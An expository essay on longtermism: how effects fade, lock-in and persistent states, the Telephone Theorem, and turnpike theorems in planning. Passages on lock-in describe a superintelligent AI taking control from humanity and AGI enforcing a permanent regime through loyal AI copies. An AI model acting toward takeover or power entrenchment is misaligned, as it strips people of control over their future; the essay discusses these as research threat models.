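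The model helps explain why Schwitzgebel and Tarsney reach such different conclusions. A 50% chance of washout per century corresponds to r = 0.007, at which the long-term option loses badly in both versions. Schwitzgebel's hopeful figure of 1% per million years corresponds to r = 0.00000001, the last row of the table. Even if, as Schwitzgebel thinks, humanity has only a 1% chance of becoming so stable, the long-term option wins by a factor of billions in the cubic growth version. About 99% of the option's value arrives within the first billion years, the period that Schwitzgebel leaves out of his argument.

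### Not knowing the rate

Nobody knows r. Tarsney thinks it is below 0.01 a year but could be smaller than 10⁻²⁰, and that using a single best guess gives misleading results. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The chance that no nullifying event happens in a thousand years is then about 0.005% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one, an average of 45%. Using the average rate, about 0.005, would give a chance of only 0.6%. Over long periods, the average chance depends almost entirely on the lower rate, because nearly all the futures in which the difference survives are ones where the rate is low.

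Tarsney applies this reasoning with deliberately small probabilities. He assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than 0.000001. In every other case, humanity stays on Earth and r is 0.001. The long-term option is then worth about 47 times as much as the near-term one, but nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario. Adding small chances of faster travel and of stars that power vast numbers of simulated minds raises the ratio above 100 billion.

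Someone who maximises expected value and is unsure how fast effects fade still has reason to choose the long-term option. But Tarsney suggests that on some plausible views, most of that option's advantage comes from outcomes whose combined probability is around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many philosophers doubt that decisions should depend on such remote possibilities, and Tarsney shares some of that unease. Tarsney also concludes that there is some reason to care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

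### How fading limits a footprint

The same arithmetic can show what fading does to the footprint of a goal. The calculation below is an illustration with invented rates. Let the lag L be the number of years between a possible cause and the date at which the goal's outcome is due. Suppose that the number of things that can reach the outcome grows as L², as it would if influence spread across a map at a steady speed. Suppose also that each effect shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.1L), which is a loss of about 10% a year. The joint weight of everything at that lag is then

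L² × e^(−0.1L).

This weight peaks at a lag of 20 years and falls to under 1% of the peak at 100 years. Doubling the lag from 100 to 200 years quadruples the number of causes but divides the effect of each by about 22,000.

When the weights are added up over all lags, a goal ten years ahead has about 8% of the largest footprint possible in this example, and a goal 100 years ahead has 99.7% of it. The widening argument therefore holds for the first few decades but not after that. A goal a thousand years ahead depends on hardly more than a goal a century ahead does, though the things it depends on come much later.

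The peak's timing depends on how fast effects fade. If they shrank by 1% a year instead of 10%, the weight would peak at a lag of 200 years, and the footprint of a goal a century ahead would still be growing quickly. But any steady exponential fading eventually outweighs spread that follows a power of time, however high the power. Cancellation makes the weight fall sooner. If effects push in random directions, their typical combined size grows only with the square root of their number, and with 10% fading the weight peaks at ten years rather than 20.

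Exponential spread is harder to offset, because the fading has to be faster than the spread. If the number of changed births doubles about every 27 years, it grows by about 2.5% a year. The joint weight then shrinks quickly if effects fade at 10% a year, but grows by about 1.5% a year if they fade at 1%. In a finite world, this growth ends once influence has reached everyone, and after that even slow fading reduces the weight.

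All of this assumes that every effect fades at the same rate. Suppose instead that one influence in a thousand fades at 0.1% a year while the rest fade at 10%. The slow-fading influences then account for about 13% of the footprint for a goal a century ahead, and about 99% for a goal a thousand years ahead. As with uncertainty about r, the slowest rate comes to dominate, so a few very persistent influences can matter more to a distant goal than all the others combined.

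## The case that a few lasting states decide the long run

If the most persistent influences eventually outweigh all the others, someone who wants to affect the distant future should look for those. Greaves and MacAskill answer the washing-out objection this way. They accept that the effects of many choices wash out, such as whether to click one's fingers, an example from the 2019 draft of their paper. But their case for longtermism requires only that some choices have lasting expected effects, and they look for these where the world could soon settle into one of several very different states.

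### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill picture history as a path through the set of all detailed states the world could be in at a given moment. A persistent state is a region of that set where the world's expected stay, once it enters, is extremely long. One such region is "humanity exists", which includes every arrangement of cities, governments and conflicts in which people are alive, so the world can change enormously without leaving it. Another is "humanity is extinct".

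An act can then have lasting expected value if two persistent states differ greatly in value, the world may soon settle into one or the other, and the act makes the better one more likely. Survival doesn't quite fit these conditions, since humanity already exists, but the reasoning also works for an act that lowers the chance of leaving a good state. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, even on their most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting near-term extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives.

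In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill called these regions "attractor states". The newer name is more accurate, because their definition requires only that the world stays in such a region, not that anything draws the world towards it. The test of persistence also changed. The draft required the world to tend to remain in the region for an extremely long time, while the later version requires only that the expected time be long. Suppose the world has a 99% chance of leaving some condition within a century and a 1% chance of keeping it for a billion years. The expected stay is about ten million years, so the condition passes the later test, although the world would usually leave it quickly.

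Greaves and MacAskill's other examples mostly concern who governs. A superintelligent AI, one far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, might take control from humanity and keep it. Or an authoritarian country might build such an AI first and use it to dominate the world and prevent rebellions. Its leader could later hand power to an AI that had the same goals and would never age. The draft also discusses a world government, which would have no foreign rivals to force it to change. Another example is a warmer climate, though they were unsure whether climate damage qualifies as a lasting state, because people might adapt at a large but temporary cost.

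They illustrate the stakes with invented figures for the world government. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one forms within a century. Suppose also that $1 billion in grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. With 10¹⁵ lives to come, the expected gain is

10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10 million lives,

or 100 lives for every $10,000. A charity that distributes bed nets would save about three lives with the same money. The result depends heavily on the guess about persistence. If the improvement were a hundred times less likely to last, the grants would do less good than the bed nets.

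### Why this needs no forecast of details

As in the steady state version of Tarsney's model, the expected gain from steering the world towards the better of two persistent states depends on how much the act changes the odds, how long the difference lasts and how much it is worth per year. Estimating the change in the odds may require forecasting only the next few decades. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* makes this point in reply to people who think longtermists must predict the far future. The world could enter some of these states soon, and an act that influences a near event can have a lasting effect because the resulting state persists. Similarly, someone who pushes the ball into a deep valley can predict where it will be much later without predicting any of the demon's kicks.

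The other two quantities do concern the distant future, but only its broad features. Estimating them requires judging what could end the state and which state would be better on average over a very long period. The strategy therefore doesn't require forecasts of particular events, but it is still open to the objection that nobody can tell which broad kind of future would be better.

### Lock-in and path dependence

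An event can decide the long run long before the world settles into a lasting state. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) therefore defines a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples. Another is many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if this makes it permanently impossible to coordinate them.

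MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, prefers this definition to two simpler ones. If lock-in meant a state that nobody can leave, it would exclude a society whose ruler could change it at any time but never wants to. Defining it as a state that will very probably persist would exclude some contests with lasting consequences. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world and then change its system of government many times. No political arrangement would last, but which country won may still affect how good the distant future is.

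MacAskill also notes that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker forms of path dependence, because uncertainty can be reduced by any amount. He therefore asks whether an effect meets three conditions. It must be one that could easily not have happened, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change the expected value of the future, even very far ahead. An effect that fades fails the second condition, and an effect whose possible benefits and harms cancel out fails the third.

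### Why a changeable past may not mean a changeable future

MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into a lasting state even though it has changed constantly so far, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.99% within ten thousand.

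This shows only that the world could settle. To argue that it may settle soon, MacAskill looks at what has kept societies changing and asks whether technology could remove those causes. Most of the argument assumes that people will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill expects AGI to speed up invention so much that many of the relevant technologies could arrive within years or decades.

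Rulers have always had to rely on officials and soldiers with aims of their own. A dominant power with AGI could instead write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it through loyal AI police and armies. The power could keep copies of that AGI in many places and occasionally restart the original to check whether its successors still followed the constitution. Rival countries could use the same method to bind each other to a treaty if they could verify what each other's AIs would do.

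Storing the original AGI accurately is easier than keeping its values stable while it governs. If five copies of a stored digit each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 cases, and more copies reduce the risk further. But a governing AGI must also learn, which may change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting fresh copies about hard decisions, or taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. They admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AGI the intended goals reliably. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would create such a society.

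Death also limits how long rulers and their values last. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues question how much death matters for human dictators, citing an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer without ageing. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Long life would therefore most help regimes that had already dealt with coups and invasions.

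Values also change because each generation departs from those of the one before. If most future beings are AIs, their makers will be able to choose their preferences, and parents might one day do the same for their children. A dictator would not need to watch people who were designed to approve of the regime. MacAskill thinks this could stop values from changing even in a free society, if moral progress depends partly on new people who do not inherit their elders' opinions. People who live for a very long time might also edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to be permanently certain, or adopt a preference that includes wanting to keep it.

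The power to redesign minds could just as well speed up change, since people who enjoy novelty could use it to become very different. People who froze their values might also lose out to those who kept adapting. MacAskill's argument works best if the people who fix their values already hold secure power. Finnveden and colleagues think a sufficiently dominant coalition could survive such competition because no new technology would give a powerless rival a large enough advantage.

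New technology has often overturned societies. Finnveden and colleagues cite agriculture, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Invention would stop disturbing the political order if society reached "technological maturity", the point where it had discovered essentially everything it could. MacAskill adds that, well before then, advanced AI would help leaders avoid mistakes and manage floods and epidemics.

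Outsiders can also bring about change, but a single global power would have no outsiders to fear. MacAskill does not think a world dictatorship would be certain to fix the course of the future, because the dictator might choose to give up power or to think carefully about moral questions. But a dictator need never listen to critics, and MacAskill thinks people who seize such power are unusually likely to be cruel.

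Rival powers could also last side by side if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not between star systems, because an attacker would have to cross light-years of space in view of the defender. Whoever first received each star system could then keep it, so the choice between auctioning the stars and letting the first to arrive claim them could matter for billions of years. But secure borders would not be enough for lock-in, because ideas could still cross them.

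### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all of these technologies at the start. Suppose a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. It might use that time to secure its power for the next 20 years, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extends their life expectancy faster than they age.

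The outcome depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If h(t) is the risk per year at time t, the chance of holding power forever is

e^(−∫h(t)dt),

with the integral taken over all future time. This is greater than zero only if the integral is finite, which requires the risk to fall faster than 1/t.

Suppose a government has a 10% chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, starting with a decade. Its risk per year then declines roughly in inverse proportion to its age, which is too slow to keep it from falling eventually. But it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 6% chance of lasting more than a billion years. If the risk per period also halved each time, the government would have an 81% chance of never falling. With a constant risk of 10% per decade, its chance of lasting even 10,000 years would be less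 than one in 10⁴⁵.

The calculation does not show that any government's risk would fall this quickly. But if it could, the decisive event might come well before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to be an example. Their values have lasted for over 250 years in recognisable form. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and the resulting institutions enforce those values, the framers will have influenced the very distant future in a direction they would have liked.

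### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, so it falls as events rule some futures out. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. If the variance fell by a third, the odds in 2100 would be about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other, which would still leave much undecided.

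The estimate is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model, but MacAskill gives reasons to expect attempts at lock-in. In August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. If AI then improved very quickly, a small lead could become dominance, and the dangers of new weapons would give leaders a reason to secure their power at once. History also suggests that some people would want to go further and eliminate rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

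In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written online discussion, MacAskill said he considered lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Another participant's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though this may depend on what counts as lock-in. Any such estimate is affected by how broadly the term is defined, and the definition by Finnveden and colleagues does not say how large a reduction in uncertainty must be to count as lock-in.

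### Extinction may leave room for others

Extinction looks like the clearest case of a permanent state, and for humanity it probably is permanent. But MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would have a more than 50% chance of eventually building a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe.

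If both chances are exactly 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of the cases where humanity dies out. Preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than it would be without replacements, if the other civilisations would be as good as a human one. Preventing it would still be worthwhile unless those civilisations were at least a third better. The 75% reduction may be too large because, as MacAskill notes, the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability.

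Extinction therefore mainly affects who occupies this part of the universe, rather than whether anyone does. The same applies to an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the distant future must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill argues that someone who makes that comparison has no strong reason to refuse to compare one human-led future with another.

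### A civilisation can last while its quality drifts

Tarsney raises a different problem, which he calls "neutral attractors". Being large may be a lasting state for a civilisation even if having good institutions is not. If civilisations move unpredictably between good and bad conditions, saving one has a permanent effect but may have little expected value.

The long-run value of a civilisation's survival depends on how good its condition is on average. Suppose that a civilisation spends half its centuries in a good condition worth +1 and half in a bad one worth −1. Its long-run average is zero, so its survival adds no value over the long run. If the good centuries were worth +3 instead, the average would be +1 and survival would be very valuable.

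Drift would also undo reforms, whose effects Tarsney expects to fade faster than those of efforts to prevent extinction. MacAskill's mechanisms are central to the argument because they could stop the drift. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power can all become locked in, so preventing existential catastrophe is not the only way to influence the long term. They reject "Dichotomy", their name for the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or one specific, very high value. If they are right, there are more than two important states the world could end up in.

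### How many lasting states are there?

There are few clear historical examples of lock-in apart from the extinction of species. MacAskill mostly grants this for the sake of argument, but suggests that some past events did have lasting effects. An early invention could bring later inventions forward and so make every later generation richer. This effect would last even though society never settled into a lasting state, because society would keep changing but reach each stage sooner.

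Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, are more cautious. They argue that extinction and similar catastrophes have a clear mechanism that would make them permanent, while most other proposals for improving the distant future depend on much more speculative reasoning about very long chains of causes. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* expresses similar doubts because the effects of actions often wash out within years, but accepts that AGI could change this. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series that includes MacAskill's essay, finds the arguments surprisingly robust but expects that many of the proposed projects may have no effect.

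MacAskill argues more convincingly that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI than that particular political arrangements will last. The second argument depends on several untested technologies working and on someone using them successfully, whereas extinction would last without either.

### Few questions, but about the whole world

Suppose the town council wants its town to have a working bridge in ten thousand years. If a few lasting states decide the long run, most of what happens to the town this century will not matter to that goal. The council would need to know whether civilisation will survive, what values its institutions will enforce, and who will hold power when AGI arrives. A religious order that wanted its rites to continue, or a family that wanted to preserve a forest, would need answers to the same questions.

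On this view, the widening argument is partly right. Who governs the world might affect whether the bridge still exists in ten thousand years, though not whether it opens next Tuesday. But once the world has settled, a longer horizon stops adding to the things that matter. If lock-in happened in 2080, goals for the years 3000 and 30,000 would depend on largely the same events before 2080.

Even if the long run depends on only a few questions, many things can affect how they are settled. Which country leads in AI may depend on elections, factories and the decisions of a few researchers, and when the contest is close, small events could decide it. In the symposium, MacAskill suggested that most of the long-term effect of today's path dependence comes from how it influences a later lock-in event. A law about the rights of digital minds might therefore matter to the distant future even if a later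 government repeals it, provided that it first influences a more permanent settlement.

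## When systems forget their past, and what a planner can then ignore

How long the world keeps traces of its earlier states partly determines how much a distant goal depends on the present. The simplest systems for studying this are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

Suppose that two parties, the Greens and the Blues, compete for the town council, and that whichever party holds the council keeps it at each election with probability 0.9. If the Greens hold it today, the chance that they hold it after n elections is

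1/2 + 1/2 × 0.8ⁿ,

and if the Blues hold it today, the chance that the Greens hold it then is 1/2 − 1/2 × 0.8ⁿ. The effect of the starting state is the difference between the two, 0.8ⁿ. It shrinks to about 11% after 10 elections and about 0.001% after 50.

The figure of 0.9 could arise in two ways. Perhaps the incumbents are certain to win four elections in five, and the fifth is an open contest that either party is equally likely to win, whoever holds office. The history that starts with the Greens and the one that starts with the Blues then become identical at the first open contest, so the effect of the start fades. Or perhaps voters throw out the incumbents at one election in ten, whoever they are. If the upsets would come in the same years whichever party started, the two histories stay opposite for ever. The start is still useless for a long-range forecast, because nobody knows whether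 the number of upsets will be odd or even, but its effects cancel out rather than fade. Both explanations give the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from election results alone which one is true.

Now suppose that whoever holds the council today abolishes elections. Each state is then "absorbing", meaning the system never leaves it, and the effect of the starting state remains 100% for ever.

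The past can matter permanently only if the system has at least two lasting states it could end up in. If only the Greens would abolish elections, and the Blues still lose power at one election in ten, then permanent Green control is the only absorbing state, and the system ends up there whichever party starts. The effect of which party starts is 0.9ⁿ after n elections, which falls to about 0.5% after 50.

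If both parties hold elections when in power, and the incumbents keep the council with probability 0.999 each time, about 90% of the effect of which party started in power remains after 50 elections, but only about 0.005% after 5,000.

### Unpredictable states with predictable averages

Chance wipes out the past in the council example. Chaos makes old measurements just as useless in a deterministic system, as Werndl argues, but the system's long-run averages can stay fixed. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with

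4x(1 − x).

Small differences roughly double at each step, much as Lorenz's errors do, so sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 are unrelated after about 20 steps. But both have a long-run average of 0.5 and spend about 20% of their time below 0.1. Over 10,000 steps, the average is typically within 0.004 of 0.5. A few starting points are exceptions (0.75 stays at 0.75), but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

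The averages depend on the rule rather than the starting value. If the 4 in the rule becomes 3.9, x never rises above 0.975 after the first step. Under the original rule, x spends about 10% of its time above that level.

Weather and climate differ in a similar way. A gust of wind today may change which days of 2126 are wet, but greenhouse gases act more like a change to the rule, because they alter how much heat the atmosphere retains. A council that wants its bridge to survive the next century's floods therefore has reason to care about emissions but not about today's gusts.

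The comparison is imperfect, since oceans and ice sheets respond over centuries and their present state affects the averages for a long time. A system can also have two separate chaotic attractors with different averages, and its starting state then determines which averages apply.

### The Telephone Theorem

John Wentworth, who studies how minds can summarise a complicated world, has proposed the Telephone Theorem, a general account of what information survives over long distances and times. It is named after the game in which each player whispers a message to the next. *Natural Abstractions*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gives a formal version and a proof.

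M₀ is the original message, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the later ones. Each player hears only the player before, so each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ measures how much a person learns about the original by hearing Mₙ. Its unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

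A player who has no other access to the original cannot add information about it, so the mutual information never rises from one message to the next. Since it also cannot drop below zero, it must approach some limit, and steps far along the chain therefore lose almost nothing.

In the council example, if each party is equally likely to hold power at the start, the result of the next election gives about 0.53 bits of information about which party started in power. The result of the tenth election gives about 0.008 bits, and the amount approaches zero as more elections pass. If both states are absorbing, so that whichever party starts in power keeps it, every later result gives the full bit.

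The other half of the theorem describes the steps that lose no information. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Lang proves this half for messages that can take finitely many values. Suppose a listener who hears Mₙ writes down the probability of each possible original message. The step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information exactly when a listener who hears Mₙ₊₁ would write down the same list, in every case that can occur.

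Someone who hears both messages should use the list from Mₙ, because Mₙ₊₁ reaches them only through Mₙ. But if the step lost no information about the original, Mₙ adds nothing to what Mₙ₊₁ reveals about it, so they should also be able to use the list from Mₙ₊₁. The two lists must therefore agree, which makes the list a conserved quantity that a listener could calculate from either message. Lang has since replaced this version with the joint one, which also covers continuous quantities and includes a proof that the lists settle towards a limit as the chain grows.

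Wentworth applies the idea to a sealed box of gas, where the "messages" are the states of the box at successive moments. The molecules, of which a litre of air contains more than 10²², collide chaotically, so a measurement of their positions soon becomes useless. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do not change. Someone predicting the state of the gas tomorrow can do about as well with those three numbers as with any feasible measurement of the molecules.

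An agent may be able to ignore most details for the same reason. Chan and colleagues describe a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction, which have more stable effects than the movements of its individual hairs. It can ignore the hairs because noise soon swamps the effects of their movements.

To apply the theorem to history, we have to count everything in the world at a given moment as part of that moment's "message." People sometimes forget an idea for centuries and then recover it from a book, which held the idea the whole time. A chain that included only what living people remembered would leave out the book, breaking the theorem's assumption that everything passes through the previous message.

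### What the theorem leaves open

The Telephone Theorem does not give the rate at which information is lost. Information about the start eventually disappears whether incumbents keep the council with probability 0.9 or 0.999, but it takes about a hundred times as long in the second case. Someone with a goal 50 elections ahead would need to know which case applied.

Chan and colleagues make a related objection with the example of a rotating gear. Its speed matters to a person standing a few feet away, but it is irrelevant to anyone in another galaxy, and nobody could recover it at the heat death of the universe. They argue that most useful summaries matter at moderate distances but are lost at infinite ones. Even the energy of the gas is an example, because no real box is perfectly insulated and the gas will drift towards room temperature. A goal a century ahead depends on whatever lasts a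 century, including much that will eventually disappear.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much information survives. Wentworth has cited it as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly small summary. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to the paper by Chan, Lang and Jenner, calls this false, because the theorem holds even in chains that preserve all their information. An idealised gas that obeys classical mechanics is one such chain. Its exact state tomorrow determines its exact state today, so the mutual information never falls. The three-number summary works only because measurements are imprecise or noise enters from outside.

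Surviving information may also be unusable. Chan and colleagues point to scrambling procedures that are easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. The output contains everything about the input, so nothing has been lost by the theorem's measure. But someone with the output learns nothing they can use, so for a planner the effect is the same as if the system had forgotten the input.

Finally, information can last even if no quantity ever stays exactly the same. Suppose someone cuts a piece of string to match another, with a typical error of one millimetre, then throws the first away and copies the copy. After 100 rounds, the typical error is 10 millimetres, and it keeps growing. But suppose they cut two copies of every string before throwing it away. The number of strings then doubles each round, and errors in different strings partly cancel. Their average length still shifts slightly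 every round, but by less and less, and it typically stays within about one millimetre of the original.

Copying on this scale explains how a text or custom can outlast every object and person that carries it. The plan that Finnveden and colleagues describe for preserving an AI's values also relies on such copying. So whether a feature of the world fades can depend on how much effort people put into preserving it.

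Chan and colleagues agree with Wentworth that small summaries often suffice at a distance, but they think the evidence for this comes from examples, not the theorem. If they are right, the theorem gives little independent support to the claim that distant goals depend on few things. It does suggest looking at quantities that change very slowly or exist in many copies.

### Plans that converge on the same middle

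A planner may be able to ignore the distant past or future even in a system where the effects of the past never fade. This is because the best plans over long horizons tend to spend most of their time near one path or steady state, almost regardless of where they start and end. This tendency is called the turnpike property. A steady state is a condition that a planner can maintain indefinitely by repeating the same action.

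Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, give several exact definitions. In the most general one, a person first chooses how close to the steady state counts as near. The time that an optimal plan spends further away than that must then have a ceiling that stays the same however long the horizon is. The exponential version is stronger. In a plan with T steps, the distance from the steady state at step t must be at most

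C(ρᵗ + ρᵀ⁻ᵗ),

where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The first term describes how the influence of the start fades, and the second describes how the influence of the end grows as it approaches.

A small example shows where these terms come from. The town has a reservoir whose level is x centimetres above or below the ideal. At each step the council can change the level by u, so

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

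Each step adds a penalty of x² for being away from the ideal and u² for changing the level. The council wants to minimise the total penalty over all the steps, and it must reach a required level at the end.

In the best plan, no small change to a single level can reduce the total cost. Changing x(t) affects the cost of that level and the cost of the moves just before and after it. These effects balance when

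x(t+1) = 3x(t) − x(t−1).

The solutions combine powers of the two numbers r for which r² = 3r − 1, which are about 0.382 and 2.618. Since 2.618 is 1/0.382, every optimal plan has the form

x(t) = a × 0.382ᵗ + b × 0.382ᵀ⁻ᵗ.

In a long plan, a is almost equal to the starting level, and b is almost equal to the required final level. Far from the end, the best plan therefore multiplies x by 0.382 at each step.

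Suppose the level is 100 now and must be 100 again in ten steps. The best plan lets the level fall and then raises it again. To the nearest centimetre, the levels are 100, 38, 15, 6, 2, 2, 2, 6, 15, 38 and 100. With either 100 or 1,000 steps, the level would be within one centimetre of the ideal at all but ten points, five at each end.

The required final level barely affects what the council should do today. With T steps to go, raising it by one centimetre changes today's move by about 2.24 × 0.382ᵀ centimetres. When T is 20, a council that must finish at +100 and one that must finish at −100 should make first moves that differ by about two millionths of a centimetre.

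Left alone, this reservoir would stay at whatever level it had, so the influence of the past fades only because of the plan. If an unexpected flood raises the level by 100 centimetres in the middle of a long plan, less than one centimetre of that rise remains after five steps because the council corrects for it. Such corrections work only if no shock destroys the council's ability to respond.

How much this helps depends on the costs. For three sets of costs, the table shows how much today's move changes when the required final level changes, as a percentage of the change in the final level.

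| Steps until the end | Costs x² + u² | Costs x² + 100u² | Costs u² only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8% | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 2.8% | 5% |
| 100 | less than 10⁻³⁹% | 0.0009% | 1% |

When changes are expensive, the council has to start preparing for the end much earlier. When only changes cost anything, no level is better than another, so the best plan is a straight line from the starting level to the final one, and there is no turnpike. The influence of the final level still declines, but only in proportion to 1/T.

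### The growth theorem

The idea came from economics. Faulwasser and Grüne trace early observations of it to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it in 1958 after the turnpike, an American word for a toll road.

Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow considered an economy that produces several kinds of capital and wants as much as possible of a particular mix at a distant date. One country might want to end up with many ships, and another with many hospitals. In von Neumann's model, there is one mix of capital that lets everything grow together at the fastest steady rate. They argued that over a long enough period both countries should first move towards that mix, grow with it for most of the time, and convert to ships or hospitals only near the end. They compared the fastest-growing mix to "a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor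 roads" (reproduced in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*). A driver going only to the next village may do better on the minor roads, but on a long journey it is better to take the turnpike, even if reaching it means going out of the way.

Suppose, for illustration, that capital grows at 5% a year in the fastest mix and at 4% in the mix the country wants at the end, and that converting to the fastest mix and back wastes 10% of the capital. The detour leaves the country with more capital only if the plan lasts more than about 11 years. Over a century, the country ends up with about 2.3 times as much as it would have had without the detour.

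In this version the turnpike is a path of steady growth rather than a fixed state. Trélat and Zuazua describe other turnpikes that move. For instance, in a model of a 1,500-metre race, the runner's best speed is nearly constant except at the start and finish, although their position changes throughout.

A plan also has to leave the turnpike if the goal requires something else at the end. Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate this with a fishery in which the highest sustainable fish density is 5. From starting densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, the best plans all bring the density to 2.75 and hold it there until near the end. They then call for fishing at the maximum rate, because the objective gives no value to fish left afterwards. Someone watching such a plan could not tell, for most of its course, what would happen at the end.

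The growth theorem bears on the widening argument in two ways. It suggests that what a planner should do now depends very little on the details of a sufficiently distant goal. But it doesn't show that the planner can ignore most of the world. The fastest mix of capital may involve every industry in the country, so a government that only wants ships could spend decades managing farms, mines and schools. The turnpike property limits how far ahead a planner has to look, and leaves open how many things the planner has to look at. (Resources useful for many different ends may play the same part for other distant goals.)

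### When the start or the end still matters

For problems like the reservoir, with linear rules and penalties that rise with the square of each deviation, Trélat and Zuazua prove that the exponential bound holds for every starting state and every final state. Their theorem mainly requires that deviations in every direction be penalized and that the planner be able to steer the system from any state to any other. The horizon must also exceed some minimum length.

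Most real systems are nonlinear, and for nonlinear systems the main theorem is only local. It applies to plans that stay within some neighbourhood of a good steady state, but does not show whether the best plan overall stays there.

*Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems* (Huang and Song, 2026) proves that changing the reward for the final state alters the first move by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. In the linear approximation, the effect of a known future disturbance on the first move also shrinks exponentially with how far ahead the disturbance is. A similar restriction applies here, because the result covers only solutions close to a single steady state. These solutions satisfy the first-order conditions for a best plan, but they may not be the best plans. A new final reward that made some distant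 state far more attractive could therefore change the first move a great deal without contradicting the theorem.

The best steady state may also be worse than constant motion. Trélat and Zuazua give an example with exactly one best steady state. A locally optimal plan of length 100 near that state scores about 52.4, where lower is better. The best plan overall scores about 45.7 and spends most of its time going round a circle some distance away. They also describe systems in which every long optimal plan wanders chaotically. These plans still share a region, but someone who knows the region can't tell from it where the plan will be at a given time.

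The failure that matters most for long-term goals occurs when there are several good steady states. In another of Trélat and Zuazua's examples, a single quantity x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 4x − 1.0226x³ + u,

and the planner pays (x − 1)² + u² per unit of time. Holding x at the ideal value of 1 takes constant effort and costs about 8.9 per unit of time. Two other steady states, near 0.059 and 1.961, need little effort and cost about 0.94 each. When the plan must end at x = 1 after two units of time, the best plan from any start below a critical value between 1.16 and 1.17 heads for the lower steady state. From any start above that value, it heads for the upper one. Two starts only 0.01 apart can therefore lead to plans that spend their middle stretch almost 2 units apart. In further simulations, the required end also affected which steady state the plan approached.

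Trélat and Zuazua chose the number 1.0226 to make the two steady states equally good. If one were even slightly better, its advantage would build up for as long as the plan lasted, while the loss from moving to it would occur only once. Suppose moving from one arrangement to another loses 50 units and then gains one unit a year. The move is worthwhile only for a planner who looks more than 50 years ahead. In a version of their example that starts at −2 with no required final state, the best plan stays near a poor steady state when the horizon is less than about 2.3 units of time. With a slightly longer horizon, the best plan moves to a better steady state.

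A longer horizon can thus make the starting state matter less to a planner, as long as moving between steady states causes only a finite loss. If no planner can move the world out of a state, no horizon is long enough to make up for starting in a bad one.

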